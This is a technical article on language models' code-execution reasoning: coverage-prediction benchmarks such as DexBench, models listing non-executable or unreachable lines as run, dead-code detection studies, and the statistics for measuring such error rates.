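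Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For x false reports among n lines, the Wilson interval is:

(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For 0 reports among 100 comments, it runs from 0 to 3.7 per cent.

Anglin stresses that n must be the score's denominator, not the size of the whole dataset. Each program has one planted unreachable line, so n for unreachable lines is the number of programs. According to her tables, measuring a proportion of 90 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes about 145 observations, and to within 2.5 points about 560. The same numbers apply to a rate of 10 per cent, because the calculation is symmetrical.

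A model that lists one comment in a program may well list the others too, so four comments in one program provide less information than four comments in four programs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors more than three times as large when the calculation accounts for this kind of grouping, and suggests stating the number of groups alongside the number of questions. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, intervals that allowed for repeated trials with the same prompt were typically 4.1 times as wide as those that did not.

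Anglin describes a correction that divides the number of observations by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of observations per group and ρ measures how alike the observations in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a test has 200 programs with four comments each, and the model reports 40 of the 800 comments, or 5 per cent, as run. Treating the comments as independent gives a Wilson interval of 3.7 to 6.7 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, the 800 comments count as 320 independent ones, and the interval widens to 3.1 to 8.0 per cent.

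Under the same correction, sampling several answers per program adds little precision. Five answers per program would produce 4,000 judgements about comments, 20 for each program. If ρ stays at 0.5, these are equivalent to about 381 independent judgements, compared with 320 from one answer per program. Repeated answers help to show how much a model varies on one program, but adding programs is a better way to make the overall rate more precise.

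The correction is not quite enough when there are few programs. In Anglin's simulations of texts written by 20 people, with about 30 texts each, one type of corrected interval contained the true value 93.0 per cent of the time. A further adjustment for the small number of people raised this to 94.7 per cent. Another method, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole programs at random many times and measures how much the rate changes. It fails when the model has made no false reports, because every resample then has a rate of zero. To avoid this, Anglin adds one imaginary group containing one success and one failure before resampling.

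Counting programs instead of lines is simpler in that case. If a model reports no comments in any of 200 programs, the Wilson interval for the share of programs with at least one hallucinated comment runs from 0 to 1.9 per cent.

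## How often do models report lines that cannot run?

No published benchmark reports a hallucinated-line rate. The closest evidence comes from two groups of researchers who read incorrect coverage predictions and recorded the errors. Their findings seem to conflict. Hasanov and colleagues found that the leading models often listed non-executable lines as run in short Python programs but hardly ever chose the wrong branch. Cai and colleagues, who studied Java projects, found that nearly all of the worst predictions involved branches.

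### The programs and tasks in DexBench

Hasanov and colleagues presented DexBench in July 2026 at ACL, a leading language processing conference. They objected that earlier benchmarks tested each program only along the path taken by a given input, so DexBench pairs two tasks. The forward task is ordinary coverage prediction. In the backward task, the model has to change the input so that execution reaches code the original input did not reach. For `label(25)`, it would have to make line 5 run, which it could do by changing 25 to 0.

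The 445 programs come from three public collections: 298 short functions from CruxEval, 100 somewhat more complex ones from HumanEval, and 47 programs with deeper nesting and recursion from PythonSaga. They are 10 to 78 lines long. Hasanov and colleagues kept a program only if it had a loop or a condition and a test that left some of its code unexecuted. They then picked one such test at random and recorded its coverage with SlipCover. Each program therefore has at least one unexecuted line that a model could report as run if it misjudges a condition.

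The CruxEval programs printed in the paper also contain their own test, so the model has to say which lines of the test ran. One of them ends like this:

```
12  # Test Assertion
13  unittest.TestCase().assertEqual(
14      f('abbkebaniuuwrzvr', 'm'), 'abbkebaniuuwrzvr'
15  )
```

Under SlipCover's rules, lines 13 and 14 should count as executed because each has its own instructions. The comment on line 12, the closing bracket on line 15 and the bare `else:` in the function above should not. A model could trace this program perfectly and still fail the forward task by listing the assertion as lines 13 to 15.

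### Exact-match results

Hasanov and colleagues tested 13 models, with one worked example in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of programs for which a model's list of executed lines was exactly right. The first number in each cell is for one answer (pass@1), and the second is for the best of five (pass@5).

| Model | CruxEval | HumanEval | PythonSaga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9 / 98.7 | 83.0 / 92.0 | 59.6 / 72.3 |
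| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9 / 95.6 | 79.0 / 88.0 | 36.2 / 46.8 |
| Grok-4 Reasoning | 85.6 / 86.9 | 78.0 / 84.0 | 55.3 / 68.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 / 85.9 | 50.0 / 77.0 | 6.4 / 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.9 / 74.8 | 10.0 / 31.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2 / 71.1 | 11.0 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 8.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.2 / 69.8 | 10.0 / 35.0 | 6.4 / 6.4 |
| Magistral Small | 27.2 / 62.4 | 13.0 / 40.0 | 4.3 / 14.9 |
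| QwQ-32B | 20.1 / 53.4 | 21.0 / 38.0 | 0.0 / 2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.8 / 38.6 | 5.0 / 16.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano | 3.0 / 8.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Jamba Reasoning 3B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The four top-ranked models, all commercial, did far better than the nine open ones, and nearly every model did worse as the programs became more complex. Hasanov and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater difficulty of tracking diverging paths. Length may also contribute, because a longer program usually has more comments, blank lines and bare keywords, and listing any one of them makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model has an independent 2 per cent chance of listing each non-executable line. This error alone would make about 6 per cent of its answers wrong for programs with three such lines, and about 33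 per cent for programs with 20.

The backward scores fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. On PythonSaga, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an exactly correct list for 6.4 per cent of programs but found an input that reached the target for 57.4 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B did not produce a correct list for any program, yet its first input reached the target in 21 per cent of the HumanEval programs. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that a model may find such inputs by heuristics without reliably predicting what runs. But backward scoring is also more forgiving, because an answer needs to reach only one place in the code, while a forward answer must get every line right.

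A looser score, the Jaccard similarity between predicted and recorded lines, leads to a similar conclusion. Hasanov and colleagues found that the larger open models came close to Gemini and GPT-5 Mini on this score, so the open models' lists were often mostly right.

### What was wrong with the failed answers

To find out why models failed, Hasanov and colleagues read the reasoning of the four commercial models and sorted the failures by hand into ten categories. These are the counts for the forward task, leaving out output-format errors, of which there were none:

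| Label | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable line marked as executed | 51 | 41 | 79 | 46 |
| Empty or incomplete response | 90 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Misread prompt | 57 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Skipped statement | 17 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Computation error | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Control-flow error | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lack of fact verification | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
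| Misreported answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Misjudged library function | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 223 | 89 | 88 | 83 |

In the paper's most striking result, annotators recorded 217 cases across the four models of a non-executable line marked as executed (first row), but only four of a misjudged loop or condition (control-flow row). The programs were chosen because some of their code does not run. The models handled loops and conditions well, which seems the harder part of the task, but failed on lines that a simple program could have ruled out without running the code.

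Hasanov and colleagues give only counts. Dividing these by the totals shows that hallucinated execution accounts for 23 per cent of the labels for Gemini, 46 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, 90 per cent for Grok-4 and 55 per cent for Claude. The figures for Gemini and GPT-5 Mini are low partly because these models often returned nothing usable, and an empty answer cannot contain a false line. Excluding empty and incomplete responses, the shares are 38 per cent for Gemini, 84 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, 90 per cent for Grok-4 and 57 per cent for Claude.

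These percentages are shares of each model's errors, not error rates. Grok-4's 90 per cent for listing non-executable lines leaves out its correct answers, which have no label and make up most of its answers.

The word "hallucination" can mislead here too. Hasanov and colleagues took their categories from Abdollahi and colleagues, who recorded 34 hallucinations and about 670 computation errors on regular and edge-case inputs. DexBench's forward task has 217 hallucinations and seven computation errors. This does not show that models had begun to hallucinate more, because the earlier label covered only invented results, and a model that only has to predict an output has no reason to list a comment as an executed line.

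### From labels to a rate

Any answer that contains a non-executable line fails exact match, so all such answers are among the failures. If annotators had given every failed answer exactly one label, the label counts would directly give the share of the 445 answers that contain such a line.

Each model has more labels than failures. The pass@1 scores imply about 191 failures for Gemini, 81 for GPT-5 Mini, 86 for Grok-4 and 60 for Claude, so some failures probably received more than one label. The paper prints an example from the backward task in which an answer by Claude has two, one for a computation error and one for misunderstanding the prompt. In the backward task as a whole, though, there are fewer labels than failures. Grok-4 has 24 labels there for about 39 failures, so some failures seem to have none. Hasanov and colleagues do not explain how they counted, and they report no measure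 of agreement between annotators.

Each label seems to describe a single answer. Grok-4 received 79 hallucination labels but failed all five attempts on only 70 programs. Unless one program could receive the same label several times, the annotators must also have labelled failures on programs that Grok-4 got right on another attempt.

Assuming that each hallucination label belongs to a different program, the models listed at least one non-executable line in the following share of their answers:

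| Model | Answers with a non-executable line | Exact match (pass@1), all 445 programs | Highest possible score if graders ignored those lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9% | 82% | 91% |
| Grok-4 | 18% | 81% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 87% | 97% |

The best available estimate is probably that three of these models make the error in roughly one in ten answers, and Grok-4 in more than one in six.

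The last column is an upper limit, since an answer with a false line may also contain other errors. It still shows how much a small convention can affect a benchmark. Claude leads Grok-4 by six points on exact match, and most or all of that lead could come from Grok-4 listing non-executable lines more often. Exact match could therefore rank the two models in the wrong order on how well they understand execution.

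A rate per line is harder to estimate, because the labels don't show how many non-executable lines each answer listed. If the programs have five such lines on average, GPT-5 Mini's rate could be as low as 2 per cent, with one listed in each flawed answer. Grok-4's could be as high as 18 per cent, if its flawed answers listed all five. Researchers should be able to count the non-executable lines in each program from the released data, but they would also need the models' answers to calculate the rate.

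The labels also don't distinguish between comments, bare `else:` lines and closing brackets. Statements after a `return` have no separate category, so DexBench provides no figure for unreachable lines.

Claude got 60 programs wrong with one answer, but it got 35 of them right in at least one of five attempts. Grok-4 recovered only 16 of 86. On CruxEval, four extra attempts gained Grok-4 four programs out of 298. An error that returns on every attempt looks more systematic than occasional, and since nearly all of Grok-4's labels are for non-executable lines, the systematic error probably involves those lines. A model that always counts a certain kind of line as executed would produce this pattern.

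Nobody has labelled the failures of the nine open models. Qwen2.5-72B's CruxEval score rose from 35 to 75 per cent with five attempts, so many of its errors varied from one answer to the next. The two models that scored zero throughout could have failed for many reasons, including listing nearly every line.

### Predicting lines in Java projects

Cai and colleagues tested coverage prediction as part of a study of program repair published in September 2026. They used 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. For each bug, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given the faulty functions and the tests that exposed the fault. Each model predicted which lines of those functions the tests would run, wrote a repair, and then predicted which lines of its repaired version the same tests would run. The models answered once per bug, without tools. JaCoCo recorded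 which lines actually ran.

Cai and colleagues report average precision and recall, but not how many predictions failed to match the record exactly, which is their test for an "understanding hallucination". Precision and recall are more useful here because they separate false lines from omitted ones. The table shows the results for the faulty programs. The averages for all 832 bugs combine the study's separate figures for successful and unsuccessful repairs.

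| Model | Precision, repaired bugs | Recall, repaired bugs | Precision, all bugs | Recall, all bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

"Repaired" means that the model's patch passed the developers' tests. On the repaired bugs, the three models found the same share of the lines that ran, but on average 29 per cent of the lines Claude reported had not run, compared with 10 or 11 per cent for the other two. The gap between Claude's precision and recall is about as wide on the bugs it failed to repair. Claude seems to over-report, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 add and omit lines about equally.

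It is unclear whether Claude's extra lines include hallucinated execution. Before scoring, Cai and colleagues filtered out comments, blank lines and lone braces. The filter did not cover a method's opening line or a line such as `} else {`, which normally have no instruction of their own in compiled Java. Routinely listing such lines would lower Claude's precision without changing its recall, but so would listing both branches of a condition when only one ran. The published averages cannot distinguish between these two errors.

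When GPT-5 repaired a program successfully, the average F1 of its predictions fell from 0.87 on the faulty version to 0.71 on the repaired one, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.87 to 0.92. GPT-5's precision and recall both fell, to 0.74 and 0.69, so over-reporting alone does not explain the change. GPT-5 may have misnumbered lines after its patch moved some of the code, though the study does not test this. Such errors matter for hallucinated execution because a line number that is off by one can point to a comment even if the model followed the program correctly.

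Cai and colleagues also examined 44 predictions with an F1 of 0.5 or less, 28 of them by Claude, 11 by DeepSeek-R1 and five by GPT-5. In 39 of the 44, the errors involved a branch, such as an `if` or a `switch`. Six involved exception handling, two involved return statements and two involved assignments, with some predictions falling into more than one category. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators had only moderate agreement in labelling understanding hallucinations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure also covers errors in tests the models had written, so it does not measure the reliability of the branch category alone.

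### Why the two studies point to different errors

Control-flow errors are almost absent in DexBench, while branch errors dominate in the Java study. Much of this difference comes from which errors each method could detect.

The most obvious reason is that the filter kept Cai and colleagues from seeing any comments the models listed. DexBench has no such filter, so a single listed comment makes an otherwise perfect answer fail and brings it to the annotators' attention.

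The choice of answers to inspect has a similar effect. F1 is 0.5 or less only if there are at least twice as many false and omitted lines, taken together, as correctly reported ones. If a test runs ten lines of a function and a model reports all ten, it would have to add 20 false lines before its answer qualified for inspection. A model that follows the wrong branch adds the lines of one branch and omits those of the other. If it replaces five of the ten lines with five false ones, its F1 is already 0.5. Even without the filter, then, a few hallucinated lines would rarely have brought a Java prediction into the group of 44, but a mistake about a large branch easily could have.

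Cai and colleagues chose the threshold to exclude minor discrepancies, which is reasonable for studying serious misunderstandings. As a result, 39 of 44 is the share of branch errors among very poor predictions, not among all wrong predictions.

Part of the contrast is probably real, because the programs also differ. A DexBench program is short and complete, so the model can work out every value from the text. A function from a Java project may test a field set by another class, but the model is given only the faulty functions and the tests, so choosing the right branch is partly guesswork. The models and languages also differed.

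The findings are therefore compatible. Models can follow short, self-contained programs well and still list lines with nothing to run, and the same models may lose track of which branch runs in larger projects. We cannot conclude from the Java study that models rarely report comments as executed, or from DexBench that they have mastered control flow. Rescoring the Java predictions without the filter, and counting the lines it removed separately, would show how common the error is in real projects.

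### Newer models

These researchers labelled errors only from 2025 models, which newer ones have since superseded. No study appears to have counted non-executable lines in the answers of models from late 2026, so the rate of roughly one answer in ten is for an earlier generation.

The closest recent evidence is about how well models predict outputs and variable values, rather than which lines run. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tested newer models on 400 cases from Python and C++ programs, without letting them run code. For each case, the model answers four questions: the output for an input that leads to a short run, the output for one that leads to a longer run, and the values of certain variables during and just after a loop in the longer run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best. With reasoning set to high, it correctly predicted 93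 per cent of the short-run outputs, 77 per cent of the long-run outputs, and about 65 per cent of the variable values at each of the two points. With minimal reasoning, it correctly predicted 46 per cent of the short-run outputs and no more than 13 per cent of the variable values at either point.

Long runs are not necessarily as hard for coverage prediction as for output prediction. In one case, the loop repeats five times for the short input and 1,002 times for the long one. To predict the output, a model has to track the exact values through all 1,002 repetitions, but a coverage answer lists each line in the loop only once. If the model correctly identifies which branches ran at least once, errors in the values don't affect its coverage answer.

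High scores on output prediction don't show that hallucinated execution has become rare, either, because none of the four questions requires a list of lines. DexBench gives a reason to treat predicting output and avoiding hallucinated execution as separate abilities. Of the four models inspected, Grok-4 was the only one with no computation or control-flow errors in the forward task, but it had the most labels for non-executable lines.

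## Can models recognise dead code when asked?

Coverage prediction concerns a single run, whereas a line is unreachable only if no possible run executes it. Neither line 5 nor line 9 of `label` runs for `label(25)`, but only line 9 is unreachable.

A model could answer one of these questions well and the other poorly, and most benchmarks test only one. In *CoRe*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025) criticise tests based on recorded runs for overlooking the branches that those runs did not take. Their benchmark includes questions about whether a condition on one line controls whether another line executes. Most of the ten models they tested identified such dependencies well, with F1 scores between 69 and 93 per cent. But a model can know that a condition controls a line without knowing whether the condition can ever be true.

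### Why no algorithm finds all unreachable code

If a run ends, anyone can find out which lines it executed by recording it. No general procedure can determine whether a line will ever run. The reason goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of unreachable lines. For any program `p`, they could write this:

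```
1  def probe():
2      p()
3      print("finished")
```

Assuming `p` never crashes, line 3 runs if `p` stops and is unreachable if `p` runs forever. The detector would therefore solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist. The difficulty arises even though `probe` takes no input, because a program that is still running may or may not stop later.

It is also harder to prove that a line is unreachable than that it is reachable, because a single run can show that the line is reachable, but proving it unreachable requires ruling out every run. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that a single execution can confirm a bug, but dismissing a bug warning requires showing that no execution triggers the bug.

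Turing's result rules out a method that is right about every program, but a method can still be right about most of them. Line 9 of `label` is easy, because no path leads to it. In harder cases, a path leads to the line, but the conditions along it contradict each other. Showing that they do can be very hard. If `x`, `y` and `z` are positive whole numbers and `n` is a whole number above 2, the code under `if x**n + y**n == z**n:` can never run. That is Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Practical tools usually flag only the lines they can prove will never run.

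### Finding dead code in short programs

*DCE-LLM* tested whether models can find dead code on request, including both unused and unreachable code. The programs were Python and Java submissions to online programming contests. The researchers labelled unused code with existing tools, Vulture for Python and IntelliJ IDEA for Java. They created unreachable code by inserting blocks behind conditions that are never true, using 62 patterns. One pattern rounds `a` down to get `b` and tests whether `a` is smaller than `b`. Another sorts a list and tests whether its first element is greater than its last.

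Each model classified a whole snippet as normal, unused or unreachable, so recall and precision here count snippets, not lines.

| System | Unreachable: recall | Unreachable: precision | Unused: recall | Unused: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 52.1% | 47.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o, three examples in the prompt | 36.5% | 58.7% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 80.5% | 74.9% | 13.7% | 36.8% |
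| Codellama-7B | 45.2% | 17.4% | 96.4% | 23.9% |
| Trained system | 95.9% | 97.5% | 93.7% | 94.3% |

GPT-4o found 200 of the 241 unreachable snippets, a recall of 83 per cent, but it also labelled 184 other snippets unreachable, so its precision was 52 per cent. Some of those 184 may really have contained unreachable code, because the researchers decided which original programs were clean with tools that often miss it. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut recall by more than half, so the 83 per cent may partly reflect how readily GPT-4o answered "unreachable" under one prompt.

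Every general-purpose model found fewer than half of the snippets with unused code. Codellama, a model specialised in code, found nearly all of them but recognised only 2 per cent of normal snippets as normal. The researchers attribute the low recall to the difficulty of tracking a whole program. A variable is unused only if nothing later reads it, while an impossible condition often depends on only a few nearby lines. The labels may also lower recall, because a model loses points when its answer differs from Vulture's about what counts as unused. Low recall on unused code is not evidence of hallucinated execution, because unused code such as line 7 of `label` does run.

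The trained system first labels the snippet with a small classifier based on CodeBERT, an older language model for code. To locate the dead code, it removes one line at a time, or masks the condition if the line has one, and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the label "unused" or "unreachable" falls. It then passes the most suspicious lines to a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model, which makes the final judgement, explains it and proposes a correction.

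Nearly all the gain in recognition came from the classifier. The F1 score for unreachable code was 96.60 per cent without the language model and 96.65 per cent with the full system. The language model mainly added the explanations and corrections.

The researchers kept 30 of the 62 patterns out of training, so the system had not simply memorised the test conditions. But the contrasting examples were programs with no inserted block, so the system could still have learned to spot insertions without working out whether their conditions could ever be true.

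Development environments and checkers did far worse on the inserted patterns. IntelliJ IDEA detected 18 of the 62, and UCDetector, a Java checker, detected none. This comparison favours the models, because the researchers collected patterns that most of these tools miss. The tools are much better at simple cases. Vulture, for instance, finds code after a `return`, the case where a model's report that a line ran is hardest to justify.

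### Ruling out a path

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*. They gave models a path through a Python program, written as a series of code blocks and branch decisions, and asked whether any input could make the program follow it. If no input can, the path is infeasible, but a line on it is unreachable only if every other path to that line is infeasible too. For example, if a program tests `if x > 0:` and later `if x < 0:` without changing `x` in between, no run enters both branches, yet each branch runs for some inputs.

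All 120 programs contained a division-by-zero bug. Wang and colleagues extracted 2,010 paths and labelled 307 by hand as valid, 258 as infeasible, and 1,445 as valid until the program divided by zero and crashed. None of the 14 models reached an F1 score of 40 per cent on the infeasible paths.

Qwen3-235B, which does not reason at length before answering, recognised only 7 per cent of the infeasible paths. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, recognised 96.5 per cent, but only 18.4 per cent of the paths it called infeasible were. Calling every path infeasible would have been correct for 12.8 per cent of them.

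The labels may explain part of this. In the division-by-zero class, the listed path can continue past the crash. No run could complete such a path, so "infeasible" is a defensible label even though the prompt defined the classes differently. But the models did little better when they chose only between valid and infeasible paths. The best of the six models tested this way was right 61 per cent of the time, while always answering "valid" would have scored 54 per cent.

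In one example, DeepSeek-R1 found the division by zero and explained it correctly. It then got stuck on a branch condition that the program would crash before reaching, and changed its answer to "infeasible". Wang and colleagues describe this as overthinking. It also resembles hallucinated execution, because the model kept reasoning about what the program would do after the crash.

The same models were often better at finding an input that makes a program follow a given path. OpenAI's o4-mini did this for 66 per cent of the paths in a set of contest programs with 103 branch statements on average. The two tasks used different programs, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A difference would make sense, though, because ruling out a path requires reasoning about all inputs, rather than finding one that works.

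Newer models also wrongly declare some things impossible. Li and colleagues collected 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. They gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, access to the kernel source and asked it whether each reported error could occur. It correctly dismissed 124 false alarms, but it also dismissed 18 of the 40 real bugs. When told to be especially careful about missing bugs, it dismissed 11 real bugs instead of 18.

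One of the bugs in the dataset shows how such a mistake can arise. The code rejects any value above 16 before using it as the limit of a loop, so writing past the end of a 16-element array looks impossible. But the value is a 64-bit number that the program later stores in 32 bits, so some negative numbers pass the check and then become 17. The check is right next to the loop, but the type that makes it inadequate is defined elsewhere.

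### When the source text is not enough

Li and colleagues also describe a branch that looks reachable in the source but cannot run in the program they analysed. It depends on a helper function with two versions, shown here in simplified form:

```
#if WIDE_AUDIO
bool wide_audio() { return true; }
#else
bool wide_audio() { return false; }
#endif
```

`WIDE_AUDIO` is an option in the build configuration, which determines which parts of the source the compiler includes. The option was off in the kernel they analysed, so the helper always returned false and the branch could never execute. The condition that used the helper was about 100 lines before the operation in the warning, in a function of roughly 400 lines.

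The driver's source alone does not show which version the compiler used. A model given only that source may therefore reason correctly about the text but wrongly call the branch reachable in the compiled program. Li and colleagues give this case as an illustration and do not report a model failing on it. They note that supplying the configuration, or removing the inactive version first, could resolve this case, although neither step guarantees correct reasoning in general.

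Python has similar cases. One pattern in *DCE-LLM* places `assert a > 0` before `if a < 0:`, so a negative number should stop the program before it reaches the branch. But Python skips assertions when run with the `-O` option, and then the branch can run. Another pattern tests whether `a` is greater than `b`, then whether it is less than or equal to `b`, and puts the supposedly dead code under a final `else`. If either variable holds the floating-point value NaN ("not a number"), both comparisons are false and the `else` branch runs.

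The label "unreachable" is therefore correct only for a particular build and stated input types. A benchmark of hallucinated execution should either give the model this information or use only lines that are unreachable under every setting, such as line 9 of `label`.

### What inserted code does to predictions

Other researchers insert dead code without telling the models and measure whether they get worse at predicting what a program does. If a model recognises that the extra code is irrelevant, its predictions should not change.

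*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) altered 1,279 Python problems without changing their correct answers. One alteration added "garbage code" of three kinds: branches that never execute, functions that nothing calls, and global variables with the same names as local ones. Others added comments or `print` statements that misdescribed the program. The researchers ran each altered program to check that it still worked.

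Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested newer models on programs rewritten in four ways: inserting dead code, swapping operands, swapping blocks, and exchanging `for` and `while` loops. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, disguised Java programs by renaming variables, inserting dead code, rearranging control flow and adding indirect calls. They asked their models whether a statement about a program's result was true or false, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

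| Study | Change to the program | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | Garbage code | Average of 17 models | – | 6.5 points lower |
| Lam and colleagues | Misleading comments | Average of 17 models | – | 13.5 points lower |
| Lam and colleagues | Misleading `print` statements | Average of 17 models | – | 13.3 points lower |
| Spiess and colleagues | Four rewrites, including dead code | GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% |
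| Spiess and colleagues | Four rewrites, including dead code | GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% |
| Spiess and colleagues | Four rewrites, including dead code | Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Rong and colleagues | Four disguises, including dead code | Qwen2.5-14B | 94.6% | 85.3% |
| Rong and colleagues | Four disguises, including dead code | Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5% | 64.0% |

(The two results from Rong and colleagues are for their HumanEval programs.)

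These figures don't isolate the effect of unreachable code, because each one reflects both dead branches and other changes. GPT-5.2's large fall is especially hard to attribute to dead code, since renaming the variables alone lowered its accuracy just as much, to 75.8 per cent.

The 17 models in the table from Lam and colleagues had to answer almost immediately, in at most 200 tokens. When the researchers combined garbage code with renamed variables and rewritten conditions, the models lost on average 25 per cent of their original accuracy when answering directly, but 15 per cent when they first reasoned step by step. Three separate reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, lost less than two percentage points.

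Misleading comments lowered these reasoning models' scores more than misleading `print` statements did, even though only the `print` statements run. On the harder of the two problem sets, o3-mini at its low setting lost 12.3 points to the comments and 3.6 to the `print` statements. This shows that text with no effect on the program can change a model's account of the execution, a possible cause of hallucinated execution. It doesn't show that o3-mini treated the comments as executed, because the model could have accepted their false descriptions without doing so.

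In other experiments, the model has to find and remove disguised dead branches. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V2 and the Qwen models hallucinated more often as the number of these branches grew. Hints about common ways of building them helped. The most harmful errors removed or altered branches that were needed, which changed the program's behaviour even when the cleaned-up code looked well formed.

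### Does recognition prevent hallucinated execution?

No published study appears to have asked a model both which lines of a program can never run and which lines ran in that same program. It is therefore still unclear whether a model that can recognise dead code when asked is less likely to report that code as executed.

The insertion experiments can't show whether models recognise dead code, because they mostly score the program's output. An inserted block often wouldn't change the output even if it ran. For example, it might add 1 to a variable that nothing else reads. A model could wrongly believe that this block ran and still predict the right output. It could also recognise the block as dead and then make an unrelated mistake in the longer program. Rong and colleagues come closest to testing recognition, since they also evaluate predictions of which statements execute in disguised programs,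 but they do not ask the models to identify the dead code.

In one of their examples, a model recognised dead code while tracing a disguised program that computes a binomial coefficient. The program begins with a block that runs only if 3 × 3 − 9 is not 0, and the model correctly predicted that this block would be skipped. It also identified another inserted block that would run but not affect the result. It therefore distinguished unreachable code from unused code without being told to look for either. This is a single example, which the researchers chose to illustrate how models reason.

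Spiess and colleagues found evidence that models don't always use what they can recognise. They tested models on inputs that make a program crash. With the standard prompt, which asked only for the function's output, GPT-5.2 named the correct error in 15 per cent of cases. It did so in 81 per cent when the prompt said that the code might raise an error and included an example. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 49 to 98 per cent. A model that gives an ordinary output for a run that crashed has in effect reported that the function reached its `return`.

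The lines after such a crash are usually missed rather than unreachable. The standard prompt left no obvious place in the answer to report an error, so some of the failures may have come from following the format too literally. But when the prompt mentioned both errors and data types, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted crashes in about 4 per cent of the normal cases that it had previously answered correctly.

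Recognising a non-executable line may not be enough to stop a model from reporting that it ran. The commercial models in DexBench often listed non-executable lines as executed, though they could almost certainly identify line 3 of `label` as a comment if asked. Some of the lines they listed were probably brackets or bare `else:` lines, but it seems unlikely that the models failed to recognise all of them as non-executable.

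A direct test would use programs with planted unreachable lines and ask a model, in separate conversations, which lines are unreachable and which are executed, so that one answer can't influence the other. The most informative cases would be lines that the model identifies as unreachable in one conversation and reports as executed in the other. If these are rare, the error is mostly a failure of recognition, and better analysis of conditions should reduce it. If they are common, the model can recognise dead code but does not exclude it when listing executed lines. Repeating the test with both questions in one conversation would show whether asking about dead code first makes the list of executed lines more accurate.

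## Why do models make this error?

The researchers who counted non-executable lines in models' answers did not test why the models listed them. At least six causes are plausible, and several may contribute to the same answer, but they tend to produce different mistakes. For each cause, the table gives one wrong answer it could produce for `label(25)`. The right answer is 1, 4, 7, 8.

| Explanation | Possible answer | What happened |
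|---|---|---|
| Different convention | 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 | The model counts `else:` as a line that runs |
| Assuming that code runs | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | The model lists every statement it has not ruled out |
| Filling in a range | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | The model expands "lines 1 to 4" into four numbers |
| Losing count | 1, 3, 6, 7 | The model overlooks the docstring when it numbers the lines |
| Losing track of values | 1, 4, 5 | The model takes `x` to be 0 |
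| Misleading text | 1, 4, 7, 8, 9 | `print("done")` looks like the function's last step |

A tester can rarely tell what caused a single wrong answer, because different causes can produce the same list of lines. The tester learns more by changing one feature of the prompt or program and checking whether the model still lists the non-executable lines.

### A different idea of "executable"

A model can correctly work out what a program did and still list different lines from a coverage tool, because it counts different lines as executable. The DexBench prompt doesn't define "executable", and researchers differ on its meaning. *LongReasonArena* (2025), a benchmark of long reasoning problems, measures coverage with Python's coverage library but leaves out imports and the lines that define functions and classes. By that rule, the right answer for `label(25)` is 4, 7, 8, which DexBench would mark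 as wrong.

Statements that span several lines add to the uncertainty. Any programmer would understand a colleague who said that all three lines of a DexBench test assertion ran, even though SlipCover should leave out the line with the closing bracket.

A model could have learned a different convention from its training data, such as Coverage.py's annotated reports, which mark docstrings and many bare `else:` lines as executed. This is a guess, since nobody has traced the error to training data.

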